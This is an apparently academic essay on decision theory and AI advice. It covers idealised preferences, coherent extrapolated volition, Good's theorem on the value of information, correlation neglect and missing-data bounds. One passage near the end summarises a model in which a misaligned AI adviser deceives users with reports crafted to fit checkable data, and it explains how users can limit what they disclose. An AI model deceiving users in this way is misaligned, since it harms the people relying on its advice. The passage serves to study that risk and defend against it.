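The order in which a person learns the same facts may change what she ends up wanting. Suppose Joan gives visits to her parents a weight of 50 out of 100, and will cut her saving to pay for them only if the weight is above 70. A long talk with her mother would double the weight, and a report on poverty in old age would reduce it by 20 points. The weight would end at 80 if the talk came first and at 60 if the report did, so she would cut her saving only in the first case.

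| Order | Start | After the first | After the second | Joan's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, then talk | 50 | 30 | 60 | Keep saving |
| Talk, then report | 50 | 100 | 80 | Pay for visits |

Bayesian updating doesn't have this problem, because the same evidence leads to the same probabilities whatever order it arrives in. But Bayesian updating applies to beliefs, and a person's desires may still depend on the order in which they learn things.

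Railton recognises the difficulty. He argues that it is often fairly clear how one new fact would change someone's desires, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. Many such small changes could in principle produce a fully informed person, so there may be a definite answer about what that person would want. This works only if the order in which the person learns the facts doesn't matter, which Railton calls "a big 'if'". He also notes that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so complete information might lead a person to the same desires whatever order they learned the facts in, though he calls this another big "if".

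A defender who grants that order matters can still count an option as better for Joan if she would choose it whatever order she learned the facts in. If her choice depends on the order, neither option is better for her. But D*, which Ludwig and colleagues treat as a single choice, then becomes a set of choices, and an honest adviser would have to present the whole set.

### Why idealise at all?

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who believes that desires determine what is good should want to improve those desires first. His argument, which a reader quotes at length in a comment on Gwern's reconstruction of Sobel, uses the example of a watch:

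1. People keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a weak battery may make the watch wrong.
2. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, a weak battery could not make it wrong, and there would be no such reason to charge it.
3. Ideal-adviser theorists usually hold that a person's informed desires make things good for them, and don't merely detect what is good.
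4. So these theorists lack the usual reason for wanting desires to be well informed.

Railton can reject the third premise. He holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, and that Lonnie-Plus wants them for him because of those facts. He compares Lonnie-Plus to a fully informed physicist, who would give a particular radioactive decay a probability of one fifth because that is its objective probability. The physicist's opinion doesn't determine the probability. On this view, the informed self is like the watch, and charging the battery makes sense. But Railton still uses the wishes of Lonnie-Plus to pick out which facts matter, so Enoch can ask why those wishes should be the test.

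Another reply is that people want real things, not their mistaken ideas of them. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, discusses an example from the economist Douglas Bernheim in which Norma prefers apples to pears but mistakenly picks the red box, which contains a pear. Telling her what is in the boxes helps her get what she already wants. This is a good reason to correct people's factual mistakes, but a weaker reason to give them a more powerful imagination or new sympathies, because those might change what they want.

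Bernheim would correct mistakes like Norma's choice of box but defer to people about what they want for its own sake. Sunstein replies that governments seldom deal with things people want for their own sake. Even apples are not an ultimate goal, since Norma presumably wants them for some further reason, such as taste or health, and could be wrong about that too.

Sunstein also thinks that people can make informed, unbiased choices that are bad for them, for example by risking an early death for too little in return. He would therefore have governments presume that such choices are good for the people who make them, unless strong evidence about their welfare shows otherwise. This keeps most of the practical value of D* without claiming that D* defines a person's good, but somebody has to decide when a person's life is going badly enough to justify overruling their choices.

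### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, applied a similar idea to all of humanity. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on people's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, where their wishes would then agree. He recognised that the process might be unpredictable or its result hard to explain to people as they are now. These problems are close to those about the order of learning and the adviser as a stranger. They are more serious here because the AI would act on the result instead of offering it as advice.

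Oleg Trott's online post *Alignment* proposes that developers instruct a powerful language model to do what a chosen person would have wanted after careful thought. One reader recognised this as a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for a single person. Another reader collected objections to CEV, including that a person's mood when they hear an argument can affect whether they accept it, and that people's values may never converge however much they learn.

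One reply in the same discussion is that CEV doesn't need to find a single best answer. If there are many futures that people would love, choosing any of them would be a very good result. Another reply is that imagining people moderately improved, such as twice as clever and with ten times as long to think, may give fairly consistent answers even if imagining them improved without limit would not. Both replies are reasonable if the aim is to avoid a disaster. They help less when people disagree about which of several good futures to have, since the AI would be choosing whose wishes to satisfy.

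In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith doubts more broadly that any of the many ways to idealise a person gives a uniquely authoritative standard of what that person should value. He still thinks that people can make mistakes in pursuing what they already value, and that they can choose how much authority to give to what imaginary versions of themselves would want. A person therefore can't settle every question by trying to approximate their idealised self, and must sometimes decide what kind of person to be.

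Carlsmith's view fits Joan's situation well. If she would save 4 per cent after reading her credit-card statement, she has good reason to save that much, because she already wants to avoid needless interest. But if she would choose that rate only after a year in a monastery, the prediction is about someone she might become, and she can reasonably decline to become that person.

### Options on a par

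A perfectly informed person might also find that no option is best. The philosopher Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, in which case she says they are "on a par". Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, uses the example of someone choosing whether to become a doctor, who helps people, or a philosopher, who seeks truth. Suppose neither career is better for this person. If the two were equal, adding $500 a year to the doctor's salary would make medicine better. Most people would still find the choice hard, which suggests that the careers were not equal before the raise.

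Chang thinks a person can respond to such a choice by drifting, which means picking an option without putting themselves behind it, or by committing. A person who commits creates a new reason by deciding to stand for something, such as being someone who takes responsibility for others' health. That commitment makes medicine the better choice for them. No adviser could have discovered this reason beforehand, because it did not exist until the person committed.

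Villiger points out that parity is hard to recognise for a system that learns from choices. If tennis and football are on a par for someone and they commit to tennis, they will keep choosing it, as they would if they had always preferred it. If they drift instead, they may play tennis one week and football the next, as someone who was indifferent might. The system could therefore report a preference when the person had only made a commitment, and they might never realise that they could have committed to something else.

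He suggests programming AI systems to flag possible cases of parity. The signs would include values that differ in kind, neither option being better in every way that matters, and data that fit several explanations equally well. But some philosophers think such choices are hard because people lack information, and others think the cause is vague language or values that can't be compared at all. If someone only lacks information, a flag could persuade them to stop researching when another hour would have settled the choice.

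Villiger thinks AI can help more when a choice is easy, meaning that the options can in principle be ranked. It can find options faster and give better probabilities, as a weather app does for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. When options are on a par, a conversation with a language model may help someone find a reason to commit. Villiger accepts that obeying the model would defeat the purpose, but he argues that people can adopt a reason from its text as their own if they recognise it as a reason.

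### Choices that change the chooser

Some choices change what a person knows or values in ways they can't fully anticipate. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative experiences, and her best-known example is becoming a parent. She argues that people can't know what parenthood will be like for them until they have a child. Parenthood may also change what they care about, so that someone who loved parties comes to prefer evenings at home.

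This is a problem for D* in the feasible sense, because the missing information isn't available when the person has to choose. An ideal adviser with full information in the strict sense would have it, but only by knowing what both lives are like, which Sobel says no adviser can do.

An AI system could try to fill the gap by learning from existing parents. Villiger argues that this fails, partly because utility has no fixed scale. Its zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so converting one person's numbers into another's requires two points known on both scales. Suppose Leo, a father, rates parenthood at 80, a good holiday at 20 and a promotion at 60. Omar rates the same holiday and promotion at 10 and 30. If they are worth just as much to him as to Leo, his numbers are half of Leo's, and parenthood as Leo experiences it would score 40 on Omar's scale.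 Villiger thinks no such common points exist. Asking parents to rate how much they like parenthood from 1 to 7 is easier, but people may use the words differently, and liking something is only part of its value.

Personal data doesn't solve the problem either. A system might find that Omar watches a lot of baby videos, but to predict anything from this, it would need a general rule about how people who watch such videos take to parenthood. Villiger concludes that the system can use other people's values about parenthood or Omar's values about other things, but not Omar's values about parenthood.

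He concludes from this that AI can't make a transformative choice rational, which seems too strong. Omar can use evidence about similar people to estimate his risk of a shellfish allergy, and Villiger allows rough estimates of this kind in easy choices. The experiences of similar parents are also evidence, though weaker.

Villiger's argument about changing values is more convincing, because it applies even if the predictions are accurate. Suppose Omar's two sets of values share a scale. By his present values, a childless life scores 70 and life as a parent 50. If he has a child, his values will change, and he will then rate life as a parent at 90. If he stays childless, his values will stay as they are. Let w be the weight he gives to his present values, from 0 to 1. Life as a parent then scores:

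50w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 40w

This is higher than 70 if w is below 0.5, and lower if w is above 0.5. The best choice therefore depends on how much Omar's present values should count relative to his future ones. Philosophers have proposed several answers, but we can't tell which is right from any record of his behaviour.

### Aligning AI with roles instead of preferences

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values, which researchers in the field often treat as preferences to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They claim that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a list of preferences leaves out much of what matters. If a system records only that Joan prefers 4 per cent to 9, and not that she wants to see her parents while they are alive, it has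 no way to infer that her preference should change when they die.

They also argue that some values have no common scale. Expected utility theory gives each option a single number, so any option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. They mention one alternative, which is to give each option several numbers. Saving 9 per cent might score 8 for security and 3 for family, while saving 4 per cent scores 5 and 7. Neither option scores higher on both, so the system can leave them unranked. They also object that expected utility theory can help people pursue their preferences consistently but can't show which preferences are acceptable.

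Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with the standards of its social role, such as a good assistant, and have all stakeholders negotiate those standards. A pension adviser's standards might include disclosing every charge, asking about debts before recommending more saving, and declining commissions that reward bad advice. An AI adviser could follow these standards without knowing Joan's D*, and they would still apply if her preferences changed.

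This approach still faces some of the earlier questions. An adviser needs some idea of the client's interests in order to serve them. Negotiation can also go badly if pension companies have more influence over the standards than savers do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they aim to set out a research agenda, not to give a decisive argument for any one claim. Still, an adviser can do a decent job with an incomplete account of the client's good, as human advisers have to. If 4 and 9 per cent are on a par for Joan, a system designed to output D* would have to pick a number, but an adviser can explain what she would gain and lose with each and leave the decision to her.

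## When does more information make a decision better?

An adviser can leave the decision to Joan and still give her more facts. If a good decision is a fully informed one, she seems to need information-maximising decision support, which supplies as much information as possible and treats the resulting choice as the standard. Decision theory partly supports this approach, because under certain conditions looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers expected utility, but those conditions often fail.

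### What a medical test is worth

A patient has a 30 per cent chance of being ill. On a scale from 0 to 100, treatment is worth 80 to her whether she is ill or not, because it works but has side effects. Going without treatment is worth 100 if she is healthy and 20 if she is ill. Its average value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, so she should take the treatment. Going without would be better only if her risk were below 25 per cent.

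Now a doctor offers her a free test. It detects 90 per cent of ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 80 per cent of healthy people (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients like her, 270 of the 300 ill people test positive, and so do 140 of the 700 healthy ones. A positive result therefore raises her risk to 270 in 410, or about 66 per cent. A negative result lowers it to 30 in 590, or about 5 per cent. She should take the treatment after a positive result and go without it after a negative one. The expected utility of this plan is:

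0.41 × 80 + 0.56 × 100 + 0.03 × 20 = 89.4

The value of information is the rise in expected utility from seeing evidence before choosing, so this test is worth 9.4 points. A test that was always right would give her an expected utility of 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 94. It would be worth 14 points, the maximum for any information about her illness.

These gains are averages. Of the 1,000 patients, the 560 who are healthy and test negative gain 20 points each, but another 30 are ill and test negative, so they go untreated and score 20 instead of 80. A patient can therefore choose well on the best information available and still end up worse off than if she had never taken the test.

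### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that he was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which asks why a gambler should prefer a probability based on more evidence if each probability is correct for the evidence behind it. For example, a horse may have one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding, and another given that fact and many more. Good answered that the gambler can expect to do at least as well by acting on the second probability as on the first.

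Others had reached similar results earlier. Frank Ramsey wrote a proof in the 1920s, which was published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

The proof first splits each option's expected utility according to the test result. For example, going untreated after a positive result contributes 0.14 × 100 + 0.27 × 20 = 19.4 points.

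| Option | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 32.8 | 47.2 | 80 |
| No treatment | 19.4 | 56.6 | 76 |
| Best in each column | 32.8 | 56.6 | 89.4 |

1. Without the test, the patient has to choose one row and accept both of its entries. The best she can do is 80.
2. With the test, she can choose the best entry in each column.
3. The best entry in a column is at least as high as any other entry in it.
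4. So the best entries add up to at least as much as any single row.

These steps work for any number of options and results. If f(a, e) is the part of option a's expected utility that comes from result e, then:

Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e)

The two sides are equal only if the same option is best, or tied for best, whatever the result. Then she has no reason to change her choice, so the evidence is worth nothing.

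In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare making a decision with more information to setting tax policy. A government that can choose the best tax scheme for each state will raise total income at least as much as one that must impose a single scheme on the whole country.

### Comparing sources

Good's theorem compares having evidence with having none. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of evidence is at least as good as another, whatever someone's starting probabilities and utilities. The first source is at least as good exactly when someone could reproduce the second's results by adding random noise to the first's. If a clerk copies out the patient's results and gets one in ten wrong at random, nobody has a reason to prefer the clerk's copy to the original.

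Many pairs of sources fail this condition. A second test that detected only 60 per cent of ill people but cleared 99 per cent of healthy ones would give our patient 86.7 points, less than the 89.4 from the first test. But if the treatment were an operation worth 80 to an ill person and 0 to a healthy one, the first test would give 78.2 and the second 86.1, because false alarms would do more harm. So an adviser can't say which test is better without knowing which decision it will inform.

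### Bits and decision value

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the patient learns which of 1,024 equally likely harmless gene variants she has, she gets 10 bits, because ten such questions would identify the variant. The variant has no bearing on her illness or treatment, so this information is worth nothing for her decision. Learning whether she is ill gives her only about 0.88 bits (−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7), but it is worth 14 points.

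The number of bits a test gives about the illness is also an unreliable guide to the test's value. The patient's imperfect test gives her roughly 0.33 bits about whether she is ill, which is three-eighths of the information from a perfect test, but it has two-thirds of the value. If the treatment were milder and worth 97 points, the same test would still give 0.33 bits but would be worth nothing, because even a 5 per cent risk of illness would justify treatment and she would take it whatever the result.

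For one kind of task, the value of evidence is the amount of information it gives about the outcome. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) consider this case, in which forecasts are scored by negative log-likelihood, the measure that Binz and colleagues used for Centaur. A choice predictor trained on this score benefits from any information that improves its forecasts, even if that information wouldn't help anyone decide.

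### What a source adds to existing knowledge

The value of a source also depends on what the person already knows. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70 per cent of the people who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't, and their errors are independent. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 per cent, but flags from both raise it to 83.1 per cent. If treatment makes sense only above 50 per cent, neither source can improve the decision alone, but together they can. By contrast, an AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may add almost nothing, even if it is very accurate.

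*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a measure of how much new information could help, called agent-complementary information value. The method treats a person's existing decisions as evidence and calculates the best result anyone could achieve from them. It then adds a new piece of information and calculates how much better the result could be.

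In the treatment example, if a doctor treats exactly the patients who test positive, her decisions already reflect the results, so the test adds 0 points. A perfect test would add 94 − 89.4 = 4.6 points. For a doctor who treats everybody, the ordinary test would add 9.4 points. Researchers can also reverse the comparison and measure how much human decisions add to an AI's predictions.

This measure shows only how much a person could gain. It also requires a number for how good each result is. Hospitals can sometimes agree on such numbers for a diagnosis, but for Joan's savings the numbers depend on how she values her parents' company, which is what the adviser was trying to find out.

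### The theorem's assumptions

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the trouble in what the proof presupposes. The main assumptions are:

1. Looking costs nothing.
2. Looking doesn't change the situation, what other people do, or what the person wants.
3. The person will interpret the evidence correctly and then choose the best option, and knows this in advance.
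4. The evidence tells the person exactly which of several non-overlapping possibilities is true.
5. The person maximises expected utility, using a single precise probability for each possibility.

### Costs and side effects

If the money, pain or delay involved in the test sets the patient back more than 9.4 points, she should refuse it. Using more information also takes attention. *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* notes that many working statistical methods leave out available evidence because using all of it would be too unwieldy. When data are scarce, a rule that ignores some information can even predict better than one that uses it all.

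*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside evaluation, the software raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Staff have limited attention, and if they receive so many alerts, they may start ignoring them, including the correct ones.

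Gathering information can also change the facts. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When they need it, he says he is sure the match is dry because he has already lit it, so it can't be lit again.

Other people may also react to what someone knows. Our patient might have a 30 per cent chance of losing 1,000 dollars and be able to insure against it for 300. If the insurer learns she has taken a perfect test, it may assume that only ill people would still want cover and raise the price to 1,000. She could therefore sensibly refuse a free test to keep the cheaper insurance. She would not have this reason to refuse if she could take the test in secret.

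None of these refusals is a mistake, because in each case looking at the evidence uses resources or changes the situation, and the theorem applies only when looking does neither.

### Misreading and double-counting

A person who misuses evidence can be worse off for receiving it. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of every result, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst option. Both would do well to avoid evidence, but only because they would misuse it.

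A more common fault is correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Our patient's positive test puts her risk at 66 per cent. If an AI system then reports "probably ill" because it has read the same test, her risk is still 66 per cent. But a doctor who takes the report for a second, equally good test will calculate about 90 per cent. If the doctor were considering an operation that makes sense only above 80 per cent, counting the test twice would lead to the wrong decision.

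Amin and colleagues show that people can lose in this way even when the AI contributes something new. In their model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The precision of an estimate, τ, is 1 divided by its average squared error. A person who ignores the overlap ends up with an average squared error of:

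1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

Here τ_A is the AI's precision, and T is the sum of the precisions of the AI, the person's clues and their background knowledge. The first part is the error the person would have if all the evidence were independent, and the second is the error added by overlap in the evidence.

For instance, a doctor might have ten equally good clues about the right dose of a drug, while the AI has five, four of which the doctor also has, so the overlap is 0.8. If the doctor's ten clues together have a precision of 1, and her background knowledge also has a precision of 1, then the AI's precision is 0.5 and T is 2.5. Working alone, she has an error of 1/2 = 0.5. With the AI's estimate, her error is 0.4 + 0.128 = 0.528, so the advice makes her decision worse. If she had used the same estimate perfectly, her error would have fallen slightly, to 0.493.

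When the overlap is below one half, the AI helps even a person who ignores the overlap. Above one half, it helps such a person only if its precision exceeds 2λ − 1 times the combined precision of the person's clues and background knowledge. In the example, this threshold is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the AI would have to be more precise than the doctor's own ten clues. If the AI keeps improving and the doctor keeps double-counting, the AI will eventually do better alone than she does with its help.

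This is a mathematical model with one simple kind of mistake, but there is some evidence that the problem also occurs in practice. Amin and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances, because the radiologists combined the predictions badly with what they already knew.

Blaming people for correlation neglect is a little harsh when the AI doesn't reveal its sources. To use the advice perfectly, the doctor would have to know how often she and the AI rely on the same evidence, and when each is more likely to be right. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate new evidence from familiar evidence. That distinction also matters for choice predictors. If a model of Ruth's past choices recommends saving 3 per cent, she may treat the recommendation as a second opinion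 when it mostly repeats her own.

### When refusing evidence may be rational

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a decision rule under which a cautious person can refuse free evidence. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that her rule takes into account both the probability of each outcome and the probability of a better one. To apply it, a person starts with the value of the worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, they add the size of the step multiplied by a weight that depends on their probability of doing at least that well. If the weight equals that probability, the result is ordinary expected utility, but cautious people use smaller weights.

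Our patient might be very cautious and use the cube of the probability. Treatment without the test gives her 80 for certain. If she takes the test and follows its result, she has a 97 per cent chance of scoring at least 80 and a 56 per cent chance of scoring 100, so the plan is worth:

20 + 60 × 0.97³ + 20 × 0.56³ ≈ 78.3

This is less than 80, so she should refuse the test. She can't take it and plan to ignore a negative result, because she knows that after one she would prefer to go untreated (88.4 against 80) and would do so. The test would therefore expose her to a 3 per cent chance of being ill and untreated, which she would rather avoid. A less cautious patient who used the square of the probability would value the plan at 82.7 and take the test.

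Many people's choices between lotteries fit this kind of caution better than they fit expected utility. Most people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of 1 million, a 10 per cent chance of 5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of 5 million to an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. No one who maximises expected utility could have both preferences, because both choices are about whether to exchange an 11 per cent chance of 1 million for a 10 per cent chance of 5 million.

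In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends her rule against Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who argue that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. One argument for their view is that the cautious patient would pay to avoid free information, so someone could exploit her by threatening to reveal it. Ahmed and Salow don't take a side, but they report the reply that she isn't wasting money, because she never really had the option of seeing the result and still taking the treatment.

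They suggest a principle that holds despite the dispute: people should let their action depend on the answer to a question whenever they can do so freely. The patient could ask her doctor to carry out any plan she likes, including "treat me whatever the result". Having this choice can't leave her worse off, because it includes what she would have done without the test. A good adviser could offer her this arrangement instead of insisting that she look at the result.

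Imprecise probabilities cause a similar problem. Someone might know that one coin is fair but have no idea how another is weighted, so the second coin's chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A bet on the fair coin costs 40 dollars and pays 100 if it lands heads, so it gains 10 dollars on average. After both coins land, a friend offers to say whether they match. If they match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads equals the unknown coin's chance of heads, and if they don't, it equals the unknown coin's chance of tails. Either way, it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A person who judges each option by its worst possible average would take the bet before hearing the friend's answer but refuse it after hearing either answer. By the standards they hold beforehand, they should therefore avoid hearing it.

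Good discussed this worry in 1974. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that his theorem doesn't carry over to imprecise probabilities under the plausible decision theories now available. They add that the result depends on how a person should plan a series of choices, which is controversial. It seems unfair to call someone irrational for lacking a precise probability when they have no basis for one.

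A choice predictor causes another disputed failure. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing 1,000 dollars. The closed box contains 1 million dollars if a fairly reliable test predicted that they would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it is evidence of, recommends taking only the closed box. Skyrms adds a free offer to look inside the closed box before choosing. Someone following the theory would refuse, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and this would be evidence that the closed box was empty. Critics take such results as a reason to reject evidential decision theory, while its defenders can accept them.

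Perception can also fail to meet the theorem's conditions. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A person who glances at it can narrow the position to three neighbouring ones, with the true one in the middle. They can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays 1 dollar if it wins. Before looking, they think each has a 50 per cent chance and buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so they bet on even and lose. Wherever the hand is, a glance leads them to buy the losing bet.

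They could avoid this if they knew which three positions their glance had left open, because the true position is always the middle one. Ahmed and Salow argue that people don't always know what their evidence is. Others think that people do always know, or that a glance would favour the middle position strongly enough to make the right bet attractive. If Ahmed and Salow are right, a person can have a good reason not to look even if they would respond properly to what they saw.

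### Telling an AI adviser more

People who want AI advice also have to decide how much information to give the AI. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this decision when nobody knows whether the AI is aligned, meaning that its goals match the user's. In the paper's model, a misaligned AI does as much harm as it can without contradicting data that the user can check.

In one example, a treatment will help 40 per cent of patients. Treating a patient it will help scores 1, treating any other patient scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. Without further information, the best policy is to treat nobody, which scores 0. The user gives the AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. If the smaller group contains exactly the patients the treatment will help, an aligned AI will report this, and treating only that group will give an average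 score of 0.4.

A misaligned AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report agrees with the known total. A user who believed it would treat everybody in the larger group, none of whom need it, and score −0.6.

The user can limit the damage by revealing less. If only 25 per cent of patients need treatment, and the AI receives an attribute that separates 1 per cent of them from the rest, it can cause at most that 1 per cent to be mistreated. It can't make a case for treating the other 99 per cent, because the user knows most of them don't need it. Revealing less also reduces the number of people a trustworthy AI can help. Fudenberg and Liang conclude that the user should reveal attributes that pick out rare groups with a high need for treatment, and leave the remaining patients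 in one group. This protection is weaker when about half of the patients need treatment, because the AI could make a plausible case for treating either the small group or the large one.

This result is compatible with Good's theorem because the user in the model believes the AI's report, whereas Good's decision-maker would allow for the chance that it was a lie. The model also considers extremes, since a real adviser with a bad incentive is more likely to want a commission than to want the greatest possible harm. But the trade-off applies to less hostile advisers too. If Joan tells an AI about her debts and her worries about her parents, an honest system can use those facts to give her better advice, but one that earns a commission can use them to sell her something.

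## What can be predicted when data are missing?

Joan can choose what to tell an AI adviser, but most gaps in the data behind such systems aren't deliberate. Some people leave no records, and records never show what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Collecting more data fills some of these gaps, but a system has to fill the rest with assumptions, and different assumptions can lead to very different predictions.

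### Three kinds of missing data

Suppose a company asks 1,000 workers to choose between two pension funds, A and B, but has records of only 600 choices. Of those, 360 are for A and 240 for B. Statisticians sort missing data into three kinds, following work that Donald Rubin published in the 1970s:

- Data are missing completely at random when their absence has nothing to do with the people or their choices. A failed disk might have wiped 400 records, regardless of whose they were.
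- Data are missing at random when their absence depends only on things the records do show. Younger workers might often have enrolled by phone, on a line that kept no records. Among workers of the same age, those who chose A are as likely to be missing as those who chose B.
- Data are missing not at random when their absence depends on the missing value itself, even among people who otherwise look alike in the records. Workers who chose B might have had to fill in a paper form, which the office often lost.

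"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the absence follows a pattern. The company can correct for the pattern if it knows everyone's age. Suppose half the workers are under 40. The company has records for 200 of them, of whom 60 (30 per cent) chose A, and for 400 older workers, of whom 300 (75 per cent) chose A. If the company gives each age group a weight of one half, it estimates A's share among all workers at 52.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent among those with records.

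The company can't tell from its records whether the data are missing not at random. If 240 of the missing workers chose A and 160 chose B, 40 per cent of each fund's choices are missing. If 80 chose A and 320 chose B, 18 per cent of A's choices and 57 per cent of B's are missing. The records are identical in both cases. Splitting them by age doesn't help, because the same doubt arises within each age group. Roderick Little, who often worked with Rubin, has acknowledged that the observed data usually can't show whether data are missing at random, as Dominitz and Manski note in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

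Economists often expect choice data to be missing not at random. In a standard example, people take a job only if it pays more than a minimum they have in mind. Wage records therefore leave out people whose offers fell below their minimum, so the average recorded wage may be higher than the average offer.

### Bounds on the answer

Without any assumption about the missing workers, the company can still work out a range. If m is the share of missing workers who chose A, then A's share among all 1,000 is:

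0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × m = 0.36 + 0.4m

If the missing workers chose like the recorded ones, m is 0.6 and A's share is 60 per cent. If only 20 per cent of the missing workers chose A, its share is 44 per cent. At the extremes, m is 0 or 1, so the share must lie between 36 and 76 per cent. These limits are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, who published the argument in 1989. The range is always as wide as the missing share of the data, here 40 percentage points. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives similar bounds for answers on a rating scale, and shows that no narrower range is guaranteed to contain the true value without further information.

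More records of the same kind don't narrow the bounds. Suppose the 1,000 workers are a random sample from a whole industry. The figure of 60 per cent among recorded workers has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, because another sample would give a slightly different result. With a sample of 1 million and the same share missing, that margin would shrink to about 0.1 points. But the company would still know nothing about m, so the bounds would stay at 36 and 76 per cent.

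Election polls are an extreme case. Dominitz and Manski describe a poll from May 2024 in which 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people approached had responded, so without assumptions about how the rest would have answered, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Dominitz and Manski use "incredible certitude" to describe exact conclusions that depend on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe, and apply the term to pollsters who treat non-response as random.

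Using the full range is too cautious if it means ignoring what people have learned from past polls. Dominitz and Manski discuss a study of 4,221 state-level polls from the last three weeks of American election campaigns between 1998 and 2014. Such evidence can help justify a narrower range, provided the electorate and the polls haven't changed too much. Researchers can similarly check the past errors of a system that predicts actual choices, but not those of a system that predicts what people would have chosen if informed, because elections don't reveal those choices.

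### What a choice predictor doesn't see

Records of choices between A and B contain no direct evidence about fund C, which the company never offered. Even when an option is available, people may not consider it. Researchers in marketing and behavioural economics use the term "consideration set" for the options a person thinks about. If the company does offer fund C but Ruth never scrolls far enough to see it, the records will look as though she rejected it.

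Some people don't respond to surveys at all. Dominitz and Manski report that the response rate for the Current Population Survey, the American government's main survey of employment, fell from close to 90 per cent to 67.1 per cent in about a decade. More than 40 per cent of the survey's income reports are also missing. These figures are still good by the standards of most surveys.

Almost nobody's reasons for their choices are recorded, so records of behaviour alone can't show which choices reflect what people wanted and which were mistakes. Surveys can also miss events that shape people's lives. Liu and colleagues describe the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers used data from a large study that followed children from birth to predict outcomes such as evictions, layoffs and school grades. Complex models did about as well as simple ones that used a few facts chosen by experts.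 Other researchers later interviewed some of the families and found that things the surveys hadn't measured had been very important.

A record also shows the result of only one of a person's options. If Omar chooses fund A, nobody can observe how satisfied he would have been with B. Suppose 600 of 1,000 workers choose A and 400 choose B, and the company asks all of them ten years later whether they are satisfied:

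| Fund | Satisfied among those who chose it | Range if all 1,000 had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 420 of 600 (70%) | 42% to 82% |
| B | 200 of 400 (50%) | 20% to 80% |

A looks better, but careful planners may have preferred A and might have been happy with either fund. Without further assumptions, putting everyone in A instead of B could do anything from lowering satisfaction by 38 points to raising it by 62. The range is always 100 points wide, whatever the figures, because the uncertainty about A equals the share who chose B, the uncertainty about B equals the share who chose A, and the two shares add up to 100%. The range also always includes zero, so without assumptions, such records can never show which option is better on average. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) calculates bounds of this kind for hospital treatment and treats them as the most cautious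 of several methods.

This gap doesn't matter for every decision. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, because they already know what an umbrella does and taking one won't change the weather. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know what the drug would do for the patient, and someone choosing a pension fund similarly needs to know what each fund would do for them.

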